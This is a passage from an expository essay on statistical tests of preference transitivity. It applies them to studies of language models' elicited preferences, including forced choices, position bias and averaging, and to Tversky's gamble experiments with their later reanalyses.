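Block and Marschak proved that the general model and a mixture of rankings allow exactly the same choice probabilities. Every draw of utilities puts the options in some order, so a distribution over utilities gives a distribution over rankings. Conversely, a mixture of rankings can be turned into a distribution over utilities by giving each option in a drawn ranking a utility equal to the number of options at or below it. A good fit of the general model therefore supports the claim that each choice follows some ranking,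 but not the claim that the chooser has one utility function.

*Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2023) gives the example of a politician who tosses a coin before every statement to decide whether to speak as a committed Republican or a committed socialist. The general model fits this politician with two equally weighted utility functions, but few people would call the politician rational. The paper also reanalyzes the choices of 26 people from Tversky's experiment and a later one by Regenwetter and colleagues. Four of them violated the weak condition and seven violated the moderate condition, although the general model could account for their choices. There were only about 20 answers per pair, so chance may explain some of those violations.

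The narrow model describes a chooser with one set of scores, but a good fit does not prove that the chooser works that way. A chooser might instead draw a ranking before each choice: xyz 60% of the time, yxz 15%, xzy 15% and zyx 10%. This gives P(x over y) = 0.75, P(y over z) = 0.75 and P(x over z) = 0.9. A Bradley–Terry model with adjacent scores about 1.1 apart reproduces these probabilities exactly, even though the chooser has four rankings, one of them the reverse of the most common one. Some mixture of rankings always matches the narrow model, because the narrow model is a special case of the general one.

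Mazeika and colleagues' model lies between the two. Its draws are independent, as in the narrow model, but their variances differ between outcomes.

### What each fitted model implies

In the equal-variance Thurstonian model and the Bradley–Terry model, the choice probability depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(x over y) = F(u(x) − u(y)),

where F is an increasing function and F(0) = 1/2. If x beats y and y beats z at least half the time, neither difference is negative. The difference between x and z is the sum of the two, so it is at least as large as either. F is increasing, so P(x over z) is at least as large as either of the other probabilities, which is the strong condition.

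Tversky and Russo proved a more general result for choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. A slightly stricter form of the strong condition holds exactly when the probability of choosing one option over another depends on a single score for each, rising with the first option's score and falling with the second's. A violation therefore rules out every model of this type, not only those with normal or logistic curves.

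If each option has its own variance, the probability of choosing x over y depends on the gap between their means divided by d(x, y) = √(σx² + σy²), the standard deviation of the difference. The weak condition still holds, because the option with the higher mean is still chosen more than half the time.

The moderate condition holds too, as the psychologist Henry Halff proved in 1976 for a broader class of models. If the gap between two means is a distance and d is the time the trip takes, their ratio is a speed, and a higher speed means a higher choice probability. A trip from x to y and then to z has an average speed at least that of its slower leg. The direct trip from x to z covers the same distance and takes no longer, because d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). Its speed is therefore also at least that of the slower leg, so P(x over z) is at least the smaller of P(x over y) and P(y over z).

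But the strong condition fails when x beats z with a lower probability than the larger of the other two, which can easily happen. Suppose x, y and z have means of 1, 0.8 and 0.7 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 2. The difference between x and y has a standard deviation of 0.14, so x beats y with probability Φ(1.41), or 0.92. The difference between either of them and z has a standard deviation of about 2, so y beats z with probability 0.52 and x beats z with probability 0.56. The strong condition would require x to beat z with probability at least 0.92.

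| | Jim's advisor | Bob's advisor | Thurstonian model with unequal variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(x over y) | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| P(y over z) | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| P(x over z) | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Weak condition | fails | passes | passes |
| Moderate condition | fails | fails | passes |
| Strong condition | fails | fails | fails |
| Triangle inequality | passes | fails | passes |

The moderate condition always implies the triangle inequality. If P(x over z) is at least the smaller of the other two probabilities, subtracting P(x over z) from the sum of those two leaves at most the larger one, which cannot exceed 1. Therefore, no Thurstonian model can reproduce the choice probabilities of Bob's advisor. A Thurstonian model can still predict all three of the advisor's majorities, and its accuracy on them would then be 100%.

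When the strong condition fails, the cause may be either hard comparisons or a mixture of rankings. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, discusses an experiment in which people chose between snacks. They took KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time, where the strong condition requires at least 84%. Perhaps chocolate is hard to compare with fruit. But Si shows that the same percentages arise if nobody finds any comparison hard and people simply have different rankings:

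- 58% rank KitKat first, then M&M's, then fruit snacks.
- 23% rank fruit snacks first, then KitKat, then M&M's.
- 16% rank fruit snacks first, then M&M's, then KitKat.
- 3% rank KitKat first, then fruit snacks, then M&M's.

Separate variances do not capture every kind of hard comparison either. Suppose the child can also choose a second pony, identical to the first except for a better saddle. The child decides instantly between the two bicycles and between the two ponies, but hesitates between any bicycle and any pony. A model with independent draws cannot reproduce this. If the ponies are the pair whose mean utilities are further apart, that gap would have to be large compared with all four standard deviations, so a bicycle could not be roughly level with both ponies. To reproduce the child's choices, a model must let the two ponies' utilities rise and fall together, which the general model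 allows and Mazeika and colleagues' model does not. A list that combines numbers of lives saved with nationalities, like one of Zhou and Ackerman's, contains many groups of similar options. A model with independent draws may get the choice proportions on such a list wrong even if it gets the ranking right.

### Which condition answers which question

The choice of condition depends partly on why the answers vary. If a chooser has one fixed ranking and picks the wrong option less than half the time in every pair, the majority choice in each pair follows the ranking, so the weak condition holds, but the triangle inequality can fail. For example, Bob's advisor could rank the places ABC every day and make a mistake in 10% of his choices between A and B, 10% between B and C, and 30% between A and C, where the triangle inequality allows at most 20%. If a chooser instead makes no mistakes but changes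 rankings, the triangle inequality must hold, but the weak condition can fail.

Each condition therefore suits a different question:

- Do the majority choices follow one ranking? The weak condition is the one to check.
- Could a chooser who always has a ranking and never makes mistakes have these choice probabilities? The triangle inequalities answer this for up to five options, and membership in the linear ordering polytope answers it for any number.
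- Can a Thurstonian model with a variance for each option reproduce the probabilities? They must meet the moderate condition, although meeting it is not a guarantee.
- Can a single score for each option account for the probabilities? The strong condition decides this.

*Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* recommends abandoning the weak condition as a model of transitive individual preferences. That advice is sound for a researcher who wants to know whether each preference is transitive. But the claim that a language model has one coherent set of values means that it has a single ranking, which Jim's advisor does not. If a language model's choice probabilities clearly violate the weak condition, a single ranking with occasional mistakes cannot explain them, even if a mixture of rankings can. Held-out accuracy depends only on majorities, so it also bears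 on whether the model has a single ranking, but it cannot reveal a violation of the triangle inequality like that of Bob's advisor.

A chooser can meet all of the conditions without having a single ranking, as the chooser with four rankings does. One that breaks the triangle inequality may not have a circular preference either, because it may have made mistakes or had to answer "A" or "B" when it was indifferent between the options or had no preference between them.

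## What forced choices and averaging do to the data

All these conditions apply to choice proportions, which depend on how a researcher asks the questions and combines the answers. Mazeika and colleagues force the model to choose and average over the two presentation orders. Either step can make a language model's choices look more or less transitive than they are.

### Leaving out the neutral answer

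Osborne and Rubinstein's questionnaire includes an answer for "equally desirable". Without that answer, a language model that is indifferent, cannot compare the options or would rather not answer still has to name a winner. Every recorded preference is then complete and strict because of the format.

When a model has no preference between two options but must choose one, the data depend on how it picks. If it picks at random, the choice proportion will be close to 1/2. The same happens if it always picks "A" and the researcher reverses the order half the time. But if it settles ties by some irrelevant feature, such as which description is shorter, it will give the same answer every time, and the data will appear to show a firm preference.

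Proportions near 1/2 can also violate the triangle inequality when no preference is circular. The child who can't decide between a bicycle and a pony always prefers the bicycle with the bell to the plain one. Suppose that, when forced to choose, the child takes the plain bicycle over the pony 55% of the time and the bicycle with the bell over the pony 50% of the time. The triangle inequality then fails, because 1 + 0.55 − 0.50 = 1.05, which is more than 1. The failure comes from a small and meaningless difference between two forced answers.

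Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o values lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how allowing a neutral answer affects such results. They asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between saving a person from one country and a person from another, using every pair of the same 11 countries in both orders. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, some countries scored higher than others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", GPT-4o gave that answer for every pair, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

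Khan and colleagues changed the original experiment by always comparing one life with one life and by averaging ratings instead of fitting utilities. Their result does not show how GPT-4o would compare ten lives in one country with one life in another.

They conclude that the forced format produced the hierarchy. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, argues instead for forced choices, because developers train language models to avoid value judgments and a forced comparison brings out leanings that a neutral answer would hide. The four-point scores give this view some support. If GPT-4o had picked at random or by position, averaging over both orders would have given the countries roughly equal scores. Something about the countries evidently influenced the forced answers, but GPT-4o may have used it only to break ties.

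Other language models also give many neutral answers. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 of them to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed the answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends". These two made up between 48.2% and 100% of each model's answers. "Depends" is a sensible answer when comparing truthfulness and creativity in the abstract, and it does not mean that the two matter equally.

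The preferences a language model states when it could have answered neutrally may also be more informative than the ones it is forced to state. Mahajan and colleagues compared each model's ranking of the values with a second ranking, based on its forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the first ranking also came from forced choices, and about 0.7 when it came only from preferences the model stated with a neutral answer available. But when the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive answers remained to rank the values.

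The effect of a forced choice on a given set of answers is therefore hard to predict, and *GYROval* (2026) notes that studies disagree on whether it makes language models' leanings look weaker or stronger. Other format changes also affect answers. Khan and colleagues put 180 survey questions to five language models and found that reversing the answer scale, or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number, often shifted the answers by more than a typical difference between countries. They also had models rate cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Changing the number of points on the scale significantly shifted the ratings for five of the six cultural dimensions, and asking for reasons before the rating did so for three.

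### When position decides the winner

Suppose a language model choosing between x and y picks x 95% of the time when x comes first and y 75% of the time when y comes first. The model favors whichever option comes first by a wide margin. But if each order accounts for half the questions, it chooses x 60% of the time overall, which looks like a mild preference for x.

| Language model | Chooses x when x is first | Chooses x when x is second | Average |
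|---|---|---|---|
| Mild preference for x | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Winner depends on position | 95% | 25% | 60% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found language models that behave like the last row. They put 18 dilemmas to nine models, 20 times with the options in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, so each option's average was exactly 50%. Won and colleagues call this a position lock and count a dilemma as locked if the same letter wins a majority in both orders. Opus was locked on 11 of the 18 dilemmas and DeepSeek V4 Flash on all 18. A model that tossed a coin for every answer would appear locked on about a third of them, so the 9 locked dilemmas of Claude Sonnet 5 could be due to chance.

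Position matters much less in other tasks. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which replicated political science studies with language models, reversing the order changed the winner in about 9% of pairs.

Instead of averaging, a researcher can estimate the effect of position. *DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting language models that act as judges, adds a term b to the Bradley–Terry model for the advantage of coming first:

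- P(x over y) = F(u(x) − u(y) + b) when x comes first,
- P(x over y) = F(u(x) − u(y) − b) when x comes second,

where F is the logistic function. In the example with 95% and 25%, the scores differ by 0.92 and b is 2.02, so position has more than twice the effect of content. Without the position term, x would win 72% of the time. Averaging gave 60%.

The two methods differ on how strong the preference is, but for a single pair they always give the same winner, because in both x wins exactly when its two percentages add up to more than 100%. If position works in this way, the option with the higher score still gets the majority in every pair after averaging, so the weak condition holds. If b is also the same for every pair, the average rises with the difference in scores, so the strong condition holds too.

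But b can vary. *JEV versus LLMs* found that one model favored the second option in one study and had almost no average bias in another. If position affects some pairs more than others, averaging pulls the choice proportions for those pairs more strongly toward 1/2, and the moderate and strong conditions can fail even though each option has a single score.

### The dispute over *Utility Engineering*

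Critics of *Utility Engineering* objected that an option's position often affects the answer more than its content does, so the preferences must be weak. Its defenders replied that averaging over both orders cancels the effect, and that the Thurstonian model's variances can absorb it like other noise.

In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues argue that a language model picks the same letter in both orders to express indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. When they averaged over both orders before fitting the utilities, held-out accuracy was also markedly better across many language models.

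The car example suggests that position matters mainly when the options are close in value, and other work supports this. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that language models acting as judges show the most position bias when two responses are similar in quality. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve language models to choose between investments that differed in return and risk. Moving an option could change how strongly a model preferred it, but the order of preference stayed fairly stable, with instability only when the model was nearly indifferent between the options.

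But two options can be close in value without being equal. In the 95% and 25% example, the model has a higher score for x, but position still decides the winner. GPT-4o's answers about the car don't show whether it values the options equally or only nearly so, because the example includes only three amounts. If GPT-4o were indifferent between $3,000 and the car, and preferred $3,500 to $3,000, transitivity would require it to prefer $3,500 to the car. If it still answered "A" in both orders at $3,500, that pattern could not mean indifference at both amounts.

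The improvement in accuracy does not establish indifference either. The Thurstonian formula has no term for position, so any effect of position counts as error until averaging removes it. Averaging should therefore improve accuracy whether the position effect reflects indifference or just a habit of picking one letter.

Won and colleagues' results count against treating every fixed letter as a sign of indifference. DeepSeek V4 Flash was locked onto one letter in all 18 dilemmas, so on that interpretation it was indifferent in all of them. With reasoning enabled, it was locked in only 4, and it gave its more frequent choice in about 82% of answers on average, up from 53%. Reasoning may have created these preferences instead of revealing them, and Won and colleagues do not treat the later answers as the model's true values. Opus was locked in 61% of dilemmas through a command-line client but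 only 39% through direct access, with reasoning off both times. The change of software seems unlikely to have made Opus less indifferent.

A Thurstonian model with large enough variances can reproduce a choice proportion of 60%, so the reply about variance is correct as arithmetic. But the Thurstonian model would predict 60% whichever option came first, which in the example is wrong by 35 percentage points in each order. The fitted variance would suggest that the language model is unsure how much it values x and y, when most of the variation comes from the order of the options.

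The defenders can reasonably argue that averaging preserves the ranking if position only gives one option a fixed advantage, but the averaged data cannot show whether this condition holds. The data also give little information about how strong a preference is, which matters for claims about how many lives in one country a language model would trade for a life in another.

Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether the utilities depend on other details of the prompt. They translated the questions into seven languages, reworded them, changed the labels, introduced typing errors and placed the questions after long software-engineering tasks. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated throughout. But a varied list makes high correlations easy to get, as it does high accuracy. If the chooser with five classes of 100 outcomes reshuffled the order within every class each time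 the wording changed, its rankings under two wordings would still have a correlation of about 0.96.

### How pooling can create a ranking

Pooling can do more than blur a preference. It can produce transitive data from two sets of choices that are both cyclic. Suppose a researcher asks a language model about a, b and c under two wordings and averages the results:

| | P(a over b) | P(b over c) | P(a over c) | Majority choices |
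|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | a over b, b over c, c over a |
| Second wording | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 | b over a, a over c, c over b |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 | a over b, b over c, a over c |

Both wordings break the triangle inequality by a wide margin. The left side is 1.4 for the first wording and 1.3 for the second, going around the cycle the other way. But the average of the two satisfies even the strong condition. A researcher who saw only the last row would report the ranking abc, although the model's majority choices don't follow any ranking under either wording.

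The two cycles run in opposite directions, so averaging largely cancels them. In the cube of choice probabilities, the two wordings lie near the two cycle corners, and their midpoint falls inside the linear ordering polytope. Averaging often has this effect because it tends to pull probabilities towards 1/2. If every probability lies between 1/3 and 2/3, every triangle inequality holds, since the left side is at most 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

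If the choices under each wording fit a mixture of rankings, the pooled choices do too, because those mixtures can be averaged into one that fits the pooled data. So, sampling error aside, if the pooled choices fail this test, the choices under at least one wording must also fail it, but a pooled pass doesn't show whether the separate wordings would pass. A pooled failure of the weak condition doesn't imply that any wording fails it, because pooling can produce a cycle even when the choices under each wording follow a ranking, as in Condorcet's paradox.

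### Sixty sets of moral choices

Wasson and colleagues tested each set of choices separately before averaging, so their study shows how much averaging changed the results. The five language models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast. The options were violations of seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. In one set, a woman throws her cat across the room, a runner takes a shortcut to win a marathon, and an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year.

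The six sets run from the most to the least severe, and each contains one violation of every principle. With two presentation orders, that makes 12 vignette sets per language model and 60 in all. Each consists of 21 choice probabilities, one for every pair, taken from the probabilities of the first token. Wasson and colleagues put each set through three tests:

- Single ranking at 50%: does the model follow one ranking at least half the time in every pair? This is the weak condition.
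- Single ranking at 90%: does it follow one ranking at least 90% of the time in every pair?
- Mixture of rankings: can some weighting of the 5,040 possible rankings reproduce all 21 probabilities?

The first three columns of results show how many of each model's 12 sets passed each test. For the last column, Wasson and colleagues averaged the 12 probabilities for each pair of principles and repeated the first and third tests.

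| Language model | Single ranking, 50% | Single ranking, 90% | Mixture of rankings | After averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | passes both |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | passes both |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | passes both |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | passes both |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | fails both |
| Total | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 4 of 5 pass both |

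The separate sets are more orderly than these totals suggest. A single ranking fits 60% of them, but would fit only 0.24% if a model picked the winner of each pair at random. Of the 24 sets that failed, 21 have only one or two cyclic triads out of 35.

Some of the cycles are also hard to dismiss. In the second set, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek both have a cycle among the same three violations: a staff member interrupts the mayor's speech, a boy tells a woman she looks like her bulldog, and a former general vows never to buy American products. The cycle appears in both presentation orders, and sampling error could not have caused it, though the majorities may be slim.

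Some failures of the mixture test may not mean much. Llama 4 has only one set in which its choices follow a ranking at least 90% of the time in every pair, and that set still fails. If a model chooses x over y and y over z 99% of the time each, and x over z 97% of the time, the left side of the triangle inequality is 1.01. This exceeds the limit of 1, but few people would conclude that the model has no ranking. A count of failures does not separate cases like this from serious ones.

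Reversing the presentation order changed whether a set fit a single ranking in 8 of 30 cases and whether it fit a mixture in 5. It changed the ranking or the cyclic triads in 26 cases, though the size of the change varied greatly. In GPT-5.2's first set, authority and sanctity swapped neighboring places. In the fifth set, the winner changed in 20 of the 21 pairs for both Gemini and Llama 4, so the same number, "1" or "2", won each of those pairs in both orders, whichever violation it stood for. Both models' rankings still pass the test at 50% in both orders.

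A habit of picking one number does not fully explain these reversals, however. In the original order, both models put violations of physical care and sanctity at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, a sensible ranking. A model that ignored content would produce that ranking only if the original order happened to favor it. Wasson and colleagues have published the token probabilities, so other researchers can check whether the answers for the reversed order were matched to the right violations.

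Averaging helped Gemini most. None of its 12 sets of choices fit a mixture of rankings, but their average did. Averaging hurt Llama 4, whose averaged choices contain 11 cyclic triads, more than any of its separate sets and slightly more than the roughly 9 expected from random answers. The opposing rankings probably canceled out, so small differences decided the majorities.

The four models that passed after averaging all ranked violations of physical care as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad. Wasson and colleagues call this shared hierarchy an artifact of averaging and say that it matches none of the models' separate rankings. The second claim holds for three of the models, whose averaged rankings describe a general tendency that none of their separate sets follows exactly. But GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to its ranking in the fourth set, in both orders.

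The averaged ranking may also have little to do with moral principles. People had rated how wrong each violation was, and Wasson and colleagues note that the ratings differ within each set. Averaged over the six sets, the ratings are highest for physical care, followed by sanctity, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority and loyalty. The averaged ranking of GPT-5.2 and Gemini is the same except that liberty and emotional care are swapped. A model that only judged how bad people would find each act could produce nearly the same hierarchy without weighing one principle against another.

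The study used a single wording and read only the first token, with reasoning switched off. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make the choices more orderly. Won and colleagues' findings suggest that reasoning could at least reduce the influence of position.

### What to report before pooling

A reader who sees only averaged choice proportions cannot undo the averaging. Researchers who pool their data should therefore first report:

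- the choice proportions and the results of each transitivity test for every presentation order, wording and set of items separately;
- the share of pairs in which the same letter wins in both orders, alongside the share expected from coin tosses;
- how often the language model gives a neutral answer to the same questions when it is allowed to;
- the size of each violation as well as the number of violations.

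Much of this needs no new experiment. Mazeika and colleagues could fit a separate set of utilities to the answers from each order and compare how the two sets rank outcomes that are close together. With their ten answers per order, a model answering at random would give the same letter the most answers in both orders for about 28% of pairs, so only a clearly higher share would indicate a position lock.

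Analyzing each prompt and presentation order separately will not remove every violation. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that choices can violate the strong condition even when both stay the same.

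## Testing transitivity against chance: the debate over human choices

A chooser who satisfies a condition will sometimes produce data that violate it, because choice proportions from 20 trials vary around the true choice probabilities. The second half of Luce's challenge is to decide how large a violation must be before chance is no longer a good explanation. Psychologists have argued about this for decades, and much of the argument concerns data from eight students who chose among five gambles.

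### Tversky's five gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to get people to make circular choices. He started from a rule that looks sensible in any single choice. An employer cares more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ scores are unreliable, so the employer hires the more intelligent of two candidates if their scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise the more experienced one. Suppose x, y and z have IQs of 120, 122 and 124, and x has the most experience and z the least. The employer picks x over y and y over z because of experience, but z over x because of intelligence.

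Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder. It takes the attributes in a fixed order, as a dictionary takes letters, but treats small differences on the first attribute as ties. He built five gambles for which the same rule would produce a cycle:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
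| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave a gamble's prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. People can easily see that $5.00 is more than $4.75, but they have trouble seeing that 8/24 of a disc is more than 7/24. Tversky therefore expected some people to ignore the chances and take the larger prize when comparing neighboring gambles, but to take the better chance when the gambles were far apart.

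He did not expect everyone to do this, so he first gave 18 Harvard undergraduates a short session with the four pairs of neighboring gambles and the pair a and e. Eight of them mostly chose the gamble with the larger prize in the neighboring pairs but preferred e to a, and he invited those eight back. Over five weekly sessions, they chose 20 times from each of the ten pairs, with other gambles mixed in.

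Participant 1 took the larger prize less and less often as the gambles got further apart:

| Steps apart | Pairs | Share of choices for the larger prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a–b, b–c, c–d, d–e | 75%, 85%, 80%, 85% |
| 2 | a–c, b–d, c–e | 70%, 65%, 60% |
| 3 | a–d, b–e | 45%, 40% |
| 4 | a–e | 15% |

This participant chose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e at least 75% of the time for each pair, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight participants violated the weak condition, all in the direction Tversky had predicted, and he reported that the violations were significant for five of them.

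In an interview afterwards, Participant 4 described the rule as choosing the gamble with the higher payoff when the difference between gambles was small, and the one with the higher probability when it was big. Asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their own preferences were transitive.

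### What goes wrong at the boundary

Tversky used a likelihood ratio test, which compares the probability of the data under the choice probabilities that fit best without restriction and under those that fit best while satisfying the condition. The test statistic is zero if the observed proportions satisfy the condition, and it grows as the restricted fit gets worse. Researchers then usually use the chi-square distribution to see how large a value chance would produce.

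That distribution is correct for hypotheses that fix a probability at some value, but transitivity conditions are inequalities. The simplest is that P(x over y) is at least 1/2. If the true probability is exactly 1/2, about half of all samples will satisfy the inequality and have a statistic of zero. The statistic follows a chi-square distribution only in the other half, so the correct 5% cutoff is 2.71 instead of the usual 3.84. With several inequalities, a sample may break any number of them, and the correct distribution is a weighted mixture of chi-squares. The weights depend on how the boundaries meet near the best-fitting point.

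Under the weak condition, the permitted probabilities for five gambles form 120 boxes, one for each ranking, and it isn't always obvious which box fits best. For example, Participant 4 had the largest statistic, 15.94, which corresponds to the ranking e, d, c, b, a. That ranking disagrees with three of his majorities. But the ranking d, e, b, c, a disagrees with only one, his 70% preference for c over d, and the same formula then gives a statistic of only 3.29.

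The psychologists Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne developed a valid test in *Statistical Issues in Measurement* (1985). Under that test, only one of Tversky's violations remained significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper in the 20 years before their own, but fewer than 25 of the correction. They also counted 110 studies after 1985 that presented Tversky's result as a demonstrated violation of transitivity or of rational choice.

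But Iverson and Falmagne had used the most conservative distribution available. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) applied a more accurate method in *Violations of transitive preference* and rejected the weak condition for three of the eight participants.

Iverson himself later co-wrote a paper whose result was closer to Tversky's. *A Bayesian Approach to Testing Decision Making Axioms* (2005), by Jay Myung, George Karabatsos and Iverson, compared several models by the probability each gives the data, averaged over all the choice probabilities the model allows. The model that matched Tversky's conclusion did better than its rivals. Regenwetter and colleagues object that the rivals did not include a mixture of rankings. Their objection is relevant to whether each choice follows some ranking, but it does not support the claim that each participant had only one.

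### The search for violations of the triangle inequality

Regenwetter and colleagues tested the mixture of rankings directly. Five options give 20 triangle inequalities, which they tested together using the correct mixture of chi-square distributions.

Regenwetter and colleagues began with 107 data sets from earlier studies, each combining the choices of many people. The choice proportions fell outside the linear ordering polytope in 12 of them, significantly in four. Chance alone would produce about five significant results in 107 tests at the 5% level. But pooling people's choices can hide individual cycles that run in opposite directions, so these data sets are weak evidence about individuals. Regenwetter and colleagues do not rely on them, partly because some studies had let people go back and change their answers.

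Their reanalysis of Tversky's eight participants is more informative. The table shows it alongside Tversky's original p-values for the weak condition and those of Ranyard and colleagues.

| Participant | Weak condition, Tversky | Weak condition, corrected | Triangle inequalities violated | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.01 | 0.01 | 6 | 0.34 |
| 2 | below 0.05 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.59 |
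| 3 | below 0.05 | 0.02 | 7 | 0.01 |
| 4 | below 0.01 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 5 | below 0.10 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 6 | below 0.01 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 7 | below 0.75 | 0.46 | 0 | perfect fit |
| 8 | perfect fit | perfect fit | 0 | perfect fit |

Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that only participant 3 significantly violated the mixture of rankings, with participant 6 right at the threshold. They add that Tversky had picked these eight participants from a group of 18 because they seemed prone to cycles. If none of the other ten would have violated the inequalities, one violation in 18 is what chance would produce.

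Tversky had anticipated the complaint about selection. He argued that selection did not affect the test of whether a particular person violates the condition, because he selected people on choices from a separate session. His argument holds for the claim that some people choose intransitively, but an estimate of how many do should include the ten people he did not select.

Regenwetter and colleagues then ran the experiment again without preselecting participants. Eighteen students at the University of Illinois chose 20 times from every pair in three sets of five gambles. The first set was Tversky's, with prizes adjusted for inflation to between $22.40 and $28.00. In the second, all five gambles had the same average payout of $8.80, which made the trade-off harder. The third offered gift certificates of equal value for things like movie rentals, sandwiches and paperback books. Students saw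 other gambles between repeats of the same pair. At the end, each student played a randomly picked gamble from those they had chosen, for real money or prizes.

| Set | Outside the polytope | Significant violations |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky's gambles | 4 of 18 | 1 |
| Equal average payout | 8 of 18 | 1 |
| Gift certificates | 6 of 18 | 0 |

The paper's text says that 23 of the 54 data sets fitted a mixture of rankings perfectly, but its results table shows 36. The higher figure is more plausible, because a companion paper by the same team, *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, counts 34 of the 54 that fit both the mixture and the weak condition perfectly. The companion paper also finds significant violations of the weak condition in three data sets.

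Two significant violations in 54 tests is slightly fewer than chance would produce, and Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of intransitive preferences. But both violations came from respondent 16, and both had a p-value below 0.01. If all 18 students had always followed a ranking, the chance that any of them would have p-values that low in two of the three sets would be about 0.5%. The experiment supports the view that intransitive preferences are uncommon among such students, though respondent 16 may well have had them.

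### Why counting cycles misleads

Many researchers had measured intransitivity by counting cycles. But reversing one pair among 102 options can create one cycle or 100, as in the example of the numbered options, and cycle counts from real data are no easier to interpret.

Regenwetter and colleagues counted cycles in their own experiment by grouping each student's first answers to every pair, then the second answers, and so on. This gave 20 complete sets of answers with ten triads each, or 200 triads for each student and set of gambles. Respondent 16 produced both data sets with a significant violation, which had 29 and 46 cyclic triads. Twelve data sets without a significant violation had more than 29, and six of those twelve, including one with 49, fitted a mixture of rankings perfectly.

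A student who tossed a coin for every answer would average 50 cyclic triads. Yet that student's choice probabilities, 1/2 for every pair, lie at the center of the linear ordering polytope, as far as possible from violating any of its constraints. A high count of cyclic triads may therefore mean only that someone was close to indifferent.

Counting violated inequalities has a similar problem. Among Tversky's participants, participant 1 violated six triangle inequalities and participant 5 only one, yet participant 1 had the higher p-value, 0.34 against 0.20. Their largest violations were the same size, with the left side of the inequality at 1.15 where the limit is 1. Participant 1's test statistic was larger, 1.52 against 0.71. But many boundaries of the polytope meet near participant 1's best-fitting probabilities, so chance can push the data outside in many ways at once, and a statistic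 of 1.52 is not unusual there.

The number of cycles among majorities is also a poor guide to whether a data set violates the weak condition. In the companion paper, two data sets that each have two cyclic triads of majorities violate it significantly, while three others with four such triads fit it well. Chance can easily reverse small majorities, so a few cycles with large majorities can be stronger evidence of a violation than many cycles with small ones.

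### How much the tests could detect

Finding few violations is reassuring only if the test would detect violations when they exist. To check this, Regenwetter and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of choice probabilities at random from outside the polytope and simulated 20 answers per pair from each. Their test rejected the mixture of rankings for 76.6% of them. None of the simulated data sets fell inside the polytope, whereas most of the students' data did.

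The 76.6% is an average, so it depends on which violations are included. Most randomly drawn probabilities belong to very disorderly choosers, while someone who follows a rule like Tversky's and makes mistakes can be much closer to the polytope. For a person who always prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, but picks the wrong option at a fixed rate e, the left side of the triangle inequality is (1 − e) + (1 − e) − e, or 2 − 3e. The table gives the approximate chance of detecting a violation of this one inequality at the 5% level.

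| Error rate | Left side (limit 1) | Detected with 20 trials per pair | Detected with 200 trials per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 20% | 1.4 | 83% | over 99% |
| 30% | 1.1 | 14% | 55% |

This person's preferences are circular at every error rate, but at an error rate of 30%, the cycle is almost impossible to detect with 20 trials per pair. At an error rate of one third, the left side of the inequality is exactly 1, so testing it will not reveal the cycle, however many trials are run. Readers cannot work out from a single figure for power which of these people a study would have missed.

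### Violations that can be predicted

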